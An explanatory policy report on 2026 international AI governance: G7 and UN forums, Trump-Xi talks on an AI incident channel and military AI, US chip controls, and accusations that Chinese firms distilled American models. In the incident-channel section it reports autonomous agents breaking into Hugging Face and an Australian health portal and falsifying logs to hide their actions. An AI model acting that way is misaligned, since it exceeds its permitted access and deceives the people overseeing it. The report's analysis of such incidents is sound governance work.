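A meeting of seven leaders has advantages because they can all speak, their governments are formally allies, and the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American. John Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that a Chinese member would be a "Trojan horse", because other members might break with the group to win favours on trade, minerals or technology. He also cited Russia, which the group admitted in 1998 and excluded in 2014 after the seizure of Crimea. Trump had once called adding China "not a bad idea", according to the same story (Newsday, 2026).

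The G7 can restrain only its own members, and China is not one of them. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, and they release many of their models for anyone to download. If the G7 countries agreed to hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a Chinese developer might release a comparable one within the year.

Supporters of the club can reasonably reply that a few months can be long enough to repair software or prepare a defence, and that waiting for Beijing to agree would lose that time. They can also cite the UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so rules for American companies would cover most of the frontier. But Amodei's version of the club would also cut China out of the chip trade, which might lengthen the American lead but would give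 Beijing little reason to accept the club's rules.

The UN has the opposite problem, because its dialogue in Geneva drew wide participation but the chairs could only record points that hardly anyone disputed. China sent a higher-ranking representative than the United States, and countries that no G7 host would invite also spoke. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said the organisation has one advantage nobody else can match, "the legitimacy of its universality". Most countries will use AI built abroad, and they are more likely to apply rules they helped to write. If the UN doesn't give them a hearing, China's new organisation, WAICO, will. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also said at the dialogue that the UN has an indispensable role, which was a rather different message from the one Amodei and Hassabis had taken to Évian.

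The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is trying a mixture of the two. Its AI for Good Global Commission, which first met on 8 July, has about 44 members, including heads of state from countries such as Rwanda, Kazakhstan and Singapore, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it is unlikely to discuss when a model is too dangerous to release.

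The size of the meeting explains less than it seems to, however, because the seven leaders at Évian made no binding commitments on frontier AI either. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) judged that France had achieved as much as anyone could expect, but far less than the world needs. The United States took much the same position in both places, and it could block a strong text among seven countries as easily as among 193. A State Department official said in June that the country opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

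The UN dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate covers no later session. Tanner and colleagues summarised a Brookings discussion in July at which experts doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

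## Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026: direct talks between Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In Washington in September, they set up the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue) and agreed to create an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November, according to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. As of early December, there was no public sign that the channel was working or that the round of talks due in November had taken place.

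### Two precedents from 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Xi and Joe Biden had agreed on them in San Francisco the previous November. Officials discussed AI's risks and how to govern it, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University's centre for AI governance. They planned a second round but never set a date for it after Trump took office in January 2025.

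The other precedent came at a summit in Lima in November 2024, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The understanding was narrow because it covered only that decision, not AI used to warn of an attack or recommend a response, either of which could influence the human who decides. Neither government probably had to give up much, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

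One of these precedents was a forum that produced no lasting result, and the other was a principle that the two governments had no forum to develop. In 2026 they sought both a forum and a lasting result.

### Beijing, May: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by a US president since his own in 2017. Bessent gave the most detailed American account of the AI discussions, telling CNBC on 14 May that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said the governments would set up a protocol on best practices, mainly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal groups. On the flight home, Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails.

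Five days after Bessent's interview, China confirmed the agreement in much more general terms than he had used. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held constructive discussions and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors in the remarks the newspaper reported.

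The accounts also differed in tone. Bessent said that the United States was able to talk because it was ahead, and that it would put American best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". Guo described the two countries as major powers with a shared responsibility. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit used a phrase that Chinese officials also favour, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", so the two sides were closer on the relationship as a whole than on AI.

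The Fudan researchers thought Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors made the talks easier by directing attention to a shared threat and away from military competition. But a strict protocol on non-state actors would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, because more Chinese companies release open-weight models, which criminals can also download. Neither government has publicly addressed this difficulty.

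David Sacks, the White House's main adviser on AI, had left that post in March, and the two countries' trade teams were already in regular contact. Bessent's prominence therefore had the lasting effect of making the officials who negotiate tariffs responsible for AI. These negotiators were senior and met often, but a trade dispute could hold up their talks about safety.

### Washington, September: the SI Dialogue and the incident channel

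Reuters reported plans for the dialogue on 21 July, days after the WAICO signing in Shanghai. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, particularly after that signing. That can't be the main reason, since the two presidents had already agreed to a dialogue in May.

The first round took place in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it as part of their eighth round of trade talks, CCTV's news service reported. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier, so it was the first only within the trade channel.

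Bessent said the United States had proposed in New York that each side notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump sounded much less interested in cooperation that week. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control.

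In a Fortune article, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) saw this as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy did not fully match its public posture. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an incident channel doesn't limit what anyone may build. A president who dislikes regulation can still want a phone call if a Chinese AI agent gets into an American power company's network.

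The White House announced the results late on 25 September, and China's State Council followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
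| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this. It said that China "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but its own text still referred to artificial intelligence. The difference in wording matters only if the two sides mean different things by it. In ordinary English, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people, which is a much narrower subject than AI.

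Neither text defined an incident or named an office to receive warnings. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require a warning and what each side would have to tell the other.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials held two days of talks on this in Washington in early November. But a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September visit, was still unfinished in November, slowed by differing views within the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The AI channel could easily take longer than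 the memorandum, because militaries have much longer experience with agreements about ships and aircraft than with any involving AI agents.

### Shenzhen, November: an understanding that nobody wrote down

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next stage to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

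Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relayed the official Xinhua account. China's summary also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The American government had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

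The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more specific, a limit on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing this limit in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved

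These promises would have different effects on a ship's defences, for example. A crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so it might let a computer decide when to fire. The first version would require a person to take part every time, while the other two might allow the computer to act alone, because one shot in self-defence is unlikely to count as a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a commander who studies the evidence and can refuse, or one who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

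According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it concerns AI in general and doesn't mention armed forces. Bessent may have reported a real exchange that Beijing chose not to publish, or he may have given a general remark a more precise meaning than Xi intended.

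Until Beijing confirms it, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the one from Lima, although it would cover far more if it held. Trump and Xi were willing to address military subjects in writing, since their joint statement with the Russian president addressed reducing nuclear risks.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supported the idea but wanted clear limits on which decisions must stay with people. He told VOA that China's military hopes to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. In a war, commanders on either side could come to rely on a machine's recommendations because they have no time to question them, even if a human formally makes every decision.

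### Whether the November round took place

As of 6 December 2026, there is no public record that the next round of the SI Dialogue took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in November that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. No other known report gave that date, which was the day after Thanksgiving and therefore awkward for American officials.

The governments might count the presidents' Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. But on 24 November, five days after it, the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next round as due that month in its introduction to an article by Gilad Abiri. Officials could also have met without announcing it, but a delay seems more likely, because China's commerce ministry announced the September round within days. The new chip rules are an obvious possible reason for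 a delay, though there is no direct evidence that they caused one.

The negotiators had left the difficult details for the missing November round. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, reported in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that a person on the Chinese negotiating side said time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account listed the unsettled questions: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to do so.

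### How an incident channel would work

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described to VOA most of what the two governments would need before one could warn the other of a serious AI incident. Both would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report such incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and would probably need technical staff dedicated to the work.

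| Step | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company discovers an incident | Monitoring of its own models | Possible for closed models, much harder for downloaded copies of open-weight ones |
| The company reports to its government | A national duty to report, and an office that receives reports | Both governments still need such a system, by Triolo's account |
| The government decides whether to warn the other side | An agreed threshold | None published |
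| A named office sends the warning | Staff at both ends and a secure line | Agreed in principle, with no office named |
| The other side responds | Rules on what to share and how fast | None published |

A break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows why the details matter. Developers use the American company's website to share AI models, including many Chinese ones. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models got into its systems during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

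The Hugging Face case did not require a line to Beijing because both companies were American. If the same agents had broken into a similar website in China, someone at OpenAI would first have had to notice, and the falsified logs would have made that harder. The Chinese company might well have noticed first and told its government that hundreds of programs were attacking it from the United States. Beijing would then have known about the attack, but not that it had begun as a safety exercise.

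OpenAI would next have to tell Washington what had happened. An early report would probably be incomplete, and a company has reasons to establish the facts and consult its lawyers before reporting something so embarrassing. A useful system would therefore let companies send a short warning first and correct it later. It would also need someone on duty who understood the report, since a general emergency office might not know what an AI agent could do next.

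The threshold comes next, and American experts already disagree about where it should be. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. By that test, Washington would have to call. Kyle Chan, who had testified to Congress on both countries' AI strategies, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, so the same break-in might not count unless the agents had done real damage.

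A low threshold would produce many warnings about minor incidents, and officials might stop taking them seriously. A high threshold might delay a warning until the other side had begun to suspect an attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings suggested distinguishing accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She also said that both leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The governments could have a low threshold for contact between technical staff and a much higher one for alerting a president.

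If Washington did decide to call, it would have to provide useful information, such as which computers the agents were using, how the agents had got in, and confirmation that OpenAI had shut them down. Chinese engineers could use this to check their own systems. But the same details could reveal software flaws that American agencies would prefer to keep secret, or show what OpenAI's agents can do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

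Beijing would also have to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who supports a hotline, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A government that had ordered an attack could make the same call and blame a company's experiment, and the other side might have no good way to check. The channel would still be better than having none, especially if the two offices had already exchanged accurate warnings about smaller accidents.

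Chinese incidents might be harder to report than American ones, because more of them would involve downloaded copies of open-weight models. If criminals used such a copy to attack an American hospital, the developer might learn about it from the news, and Beijing would have nothing to pass on. American officials could wrongly conclude that Beijing was hiding the incident, so the agreement would need to specify which incidents a government can reasonably be expected to know about.

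### What companies would do

The channel formally connects the two governments, and neither government's public description of it mentions companies. But it could not work without the developers, who would usually be the first to know that one of their agents had escaped control.

American executives have asked for something similar. The day before Trump received Xi at the White House, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. He proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents, Roytburg reported. Trump and Xi's channel resembles Amodei's proposed alert system, but it covers only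 two countries and lacks the checks he wanted in place first.

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend the company against the break-in, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open-source model from China instead. Safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping defenders, because the two often ask similar questions. A channel that only announced incidents would not have solved this problem. Companies under attack also need quick access to tools and technical help, which may come from the other country.

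The White House's initial list for Trump's trip to Beijing included sixteen business leaders, and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, joined the president's plane in Alaska. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or any other AI developer took part in the New York round. This leaves the companies in much the same position as under the Seoul commitments, where each was to share sensitive details with its own government but not the foreign one.

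That could change if the talks move beyond accidents. Abiri argued that the two countries, having agreed to discuss AI's risks, should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would also take the talks beyond accidents. Officials would struggle to compare those practices without the people who run the tests, most of whom work for companies. If an incident channel led to lists of known dangerous behaviour that everyone could test for, it might be most useful to developers' security teams, but neither government has proposed such lists.

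### How much more the two governments could agree on

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so the United States is reluctant to give up its advantage and China doesn't want to accept limits that would keep it behind. McGuire still thought the talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

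Chan told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. He also thought a "grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. His first point suggests that if Chinese models catch up, the talks could become harder to defend in Washington just when both countries might need them more.

Others expected the talks to grow from a modest start. Sisson didn't foresee a breakthrough in November, but thought even a small agreement could be a foundation for more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted each government to begin by explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar case for regular contact. According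 to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has said that later discussions could produce protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities.

Hardly anyone expects a treaty soon, and everyone quoted here sees some use in talking. They disagree mainly about whether contact between officials makes larger agreements possible, or whether the rivalry limits what the two governments can agree on, however much they talk.

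So far the record supports McGuire's caution. Each meeting in 2026 produced a slightly more ambitious announcement than the last, from a dialogue to a warning line to a limit on military AI. But of everything announced, only the September round in New York is known to have taken place. In 2024 the Geneva talks also looked like a beginning, but they ended when the US administration changed.

The 2026 talks could be just as fragile because they depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would get along as long as the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reported. Trump leaves office in January 2029. A channel with permanent staff, regular test calls and a written procedure would have a better chance of outlasting him. Setting one up would be stronger evidence of progress than another announcement from the presidents. The two countries' trade truce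 also expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it, and the same senior officials handle both trade and AI.

### What two governments can do that a large summit cannot

Direct talks are better suited to handling accidents than a summit with a hundred delegations. A government that fears AI agents from one of its companies have entered a foreign network needs to reach one particular office within hours, and may have to disclose details it would never share with a large meeting. Two governments can also keep failed proposals private, which makes it less embarrassing to propose something. The United States and China are home to nearly all frontier developers, so an agreement between them would cover most of the companies whose models could cause such an incident.

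Trump and Xi can also discuss military AI, which the declarations from the AI summit series left out. A promise about military decisions matters most when it comes from the countries that might fight each other, and more than 80 other signatories would add little. Trump and Xi also have the authority to make such a promise, which a vice-minister lacks.

But a private channel between Washington and Beijing excludes other countries. Australia, an American ally, would not have received a warning through it when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's health data portal. Smaller countries also worry about what the two powers might agree to. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was referring to restrictions on exports and possibly on open models, which many developing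 countries rely on because they can't build their own.

Guo said on 28 September, when asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that people had to be careful with it, but he opposed any "globalist regulation". The incident channel is one of the few forms of cooperation that fit both positions, because China can present it as part of a larger system and the United States can treat it as a practical arrangement between two countries.

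Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The most useful result for the incident channel would be an agreed definition of an incident and a named office on each side.

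## Chip controls and accusations of copying

On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips abroad. In September, about two weeks before Xi visited Washington, US security agencies had accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. The two governments discuss AI safety while each tries to reduce its dependence on the other's technology, which affects what either will agree to.

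### What Chinese companies can buy and rent

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. The restrictions also cover companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, as the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney explains in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

The main exception is the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Few have bought it. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity" of orders to China's efforts to develop competing chips, Mint reported. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* also reported that Beijing had avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. Beijing's policy therefore now limits H200 sales at least as much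 as Washington's does.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. A developer in Beijing could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, without any chips entering China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links these rentals to a surge in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, though it says smugglers may also have taken some of the chips.

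The November rule, from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), targets these rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is small for AI training. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 cut-down chips to train its V3 model in 2024, and frontier developers now use far more.

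Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show someone. That should help ByteDance run its apps but not train its models.

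BIS says these rentals have been illegal since October 2023. This surprised many lawyers because, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power "would not be subject to" the export rules. The law firm also sees evidence of a split in Washington, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent therefore leads the AI talks with China while running a department that helped write the latest restriction on Chinese AI.

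### The Entity List, Zhipu and travel

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation American goods, software or technology needs a licence, which officials usually refuse. The department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, arguing that their research helped to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

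The blacklist bars Zhipu from buying advanced American chips without a licence. It doesn't stop the company from publishing models or selling them abroad, and Americans can still download its GLM models. Zhipu has also raised money since being blacklisted, by listing its shares in Hong Kong.

The listing doesn't stop a host from inviting Zhipu or an American from sitting on a panel with its staff, and export rules don't cover information that is already public. But explaining unpublished technology to a listed company can count as an export, even in conversation. An American laboratory could discuss its published safety framework with Zhipu, but might need a licence to share an unreleased method for testing whether a model can write malware. This complicates any plan to compare testing practices, and a cautious company may avoid even the discussions that are allowed.

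The list could also cover many more companies. In September 2025 Washington extended it to companies at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the change for a year from 10 November. The extension was due to return on 10 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

Neither the chip controls nor the Entity List stops anyone from travelling. The known travel limits are separate and come from both countries. Chinese authorities reportedly advised AI leaders in early 2025 to avoid the United States, and press reports that year described DeepSeek holding some employees' passports. In the United States, Trump signed a proclamation in 2020 that bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain links to the military, and Joe Biden kept it. No summit in the series has taken place in the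 United States, so American visa rules can't explain who was missing. Chinese limits might explain some absences, but there is no public case of a company that wanted to attend a summit and was refused permission.

### Pax Silica

Washington also organises its allies through Pax Silica, a group of governments that cooperate on everything AI depends on, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. When the State Department launched the group in December 2025, it said the effort was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025). But the members promised to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", and one of the group's purposes is to reduce dependence on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

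| When they joined | Members |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| By the end of June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Philippines, Sweden |

The table combines several accounts because the published lists differ. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) omits Chile and Panama, which were due to sign that week, and Jewish Insider does not mention the Nordic countries or the Philippines. The combined list has 22 members besides the United States, matching the total Jewish Insider reported.

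On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Neither the European Union nor any of its members signed. The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), treats economic security as part of national security and sets up working groups, including one on AI security. A day later, the Commerce Department put Singapore on its list of five countries with a high risk of chips being diverted, even though Singapore had just signed the declaration.

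The group includes three past hosts of the AI summits and the host for 2028. Beijing may therefore find it harder to see the summits as neutral, although it has kept attending.

### The distillation dispute

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The answers are especially useful if they include the reasoning behind them, because the weaker model can then learn the method as well as the result. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

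In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting* puts the number of exchanges at about 150,000 for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. As evidence, Anthropic described accounts that shared payment methods and acted in coordination, with prompts unlike those of ordinary customers. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month.

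The claims grew in September, when Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. Trump administration officials had already made accusations, and NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) now set out the government's case. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and judges that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. MiniMax and Zhipu are two of the three Chinese companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

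Some distillation very probably happened. Anthropic can see its own traffic, several American companies and agencies make the same complaint, and the Chinese companies had an obvious motive. The agencies' larger claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, has much less support. In Anthropic's February figures, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, though those figures cover only Claude.

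The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It describes DeepSeek copying American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the sources. But R1 came out in January 2025, before any of those three, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, and the error doesn't refute the charge, though it is odd in an official accusation. Their list for Moonshot even includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model.

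China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry also said that many AI companies use distillation, which is true but doesn't answer whether these six companies used fake accounts.

Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which makes the dispute relevant to safety. A model trained mainly on another model's coding answers might learn to find software flaws without learning when to refuse. Beijing has a separate concern about data leaks. Chinese users reach Claude through unofficial resellers that relay their questions abroad, and NDTV reported that data leaking through these services had attracted Chinese regulators' attention. Both governments might like to close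 the resellers, for different reasons. As of September, Washington had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

On 12 September, a few days after the advisory, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in which he asked the United States both to hold China back and to cooperate with it. He argued that AI was now helping to build its successors and that developers needed to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer had alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet.

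He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits. Third, the governments of those democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries, above all China.

But Amodei did not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China. He called on Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against smuggling and remote access, and prevent unauthorised distillation. He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could make room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Talks could begin with narrow agreements, such as the biological weapons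 ban he later proposed to the UN Security Council, and work up to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He considered a full global pause unlikely.

Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together, KPBS reported. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The essay was weak evidence of American policy, because Trump had attacked the calls for a slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China overtake the United States. Beijing had a stronger case on chips, because Washington restricted remote access to them two months later, as Amodei had asked.

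Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This is a fair reason to examine the essay closely, but it doesn't make the essay's warnings wrong. Some people who build AI also distrust the company. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to match his skills within a year. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since rival models would end his career anyway. He also said he particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Amodei gives much the same reason for not letting China take the lead.

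Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised the most practical objection. If Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while limiting its access to frontier computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei argues that China would accept narrow agreements now because they serve its interests, and wider ones later because it would be further behind by then. The narrow agreements are plausible, but it is much less clear why Beijing would trust a limit that Washington proposed only after securing a larger lead.

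### Does rivalry rule out joint limits?

Behind much of this dispute is an argument that the United States and China cannot govern frontier AI together. It has three parts:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. Any limit on AI development helps the rival.
3. Neither country will therefore accept limits.

Trump and Bessent have both endorsed the claim that leading in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. Trump said in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Bessent said that if China led, "nothing else would matter", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Amodei believes a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

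In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replied that such claims rarely explain which ability the leader would have, or why the other side couldn't counter it. Drones also need factories, minerals and trained soldiers, which a better chatbot doesn't provide. Recent history supports him. The United States has led since 2023 and has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Yet when Trump imposed tariffs above 100%, Xi restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products require, and Trump retreated.

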